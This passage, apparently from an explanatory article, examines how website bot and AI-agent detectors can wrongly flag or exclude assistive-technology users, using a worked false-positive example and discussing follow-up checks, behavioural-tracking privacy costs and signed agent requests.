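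A low average error can hide this problem. Suppose that 1,000 of a site's 100,000 human visitors use assistive technology, and that a detector wrongly flags half of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 500 assistive-technology users and 495 other people. The overall false-positive rate is about 1%, but the rate for assistive-technology users is 50%. A site can find such a difference only by testing with those users and reporting their error rate separately.

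The harm also depends on what a site does after it flags a visitor. If it responds with a visual puzzle, a blind visitor may be unable to solve it. Confirming the action by email, or delaying it for review, would give that visitor another way to proceed.

Comparing visitors with their own past behavior might help people whose input is always unusual. Zhu and colleagues expect detectors to develop in that direction. But a person's input can change after an injury or with a new device, and the site would have to keep detailed records of each visitor's behavior. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues on 150,000 users, in which browsing behavior removed 78% to 85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a new session.

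Some people rely on an AI agent because they can't use a mouse or keyboard, and better detectors would not help them. If a site blocks all agents, a correct detection shuts these people out, and the false-positive rate doesn't count it. Signed requests could let the site recognize and admit their agents, but only if its rules allow agents that act on a person's behalf.
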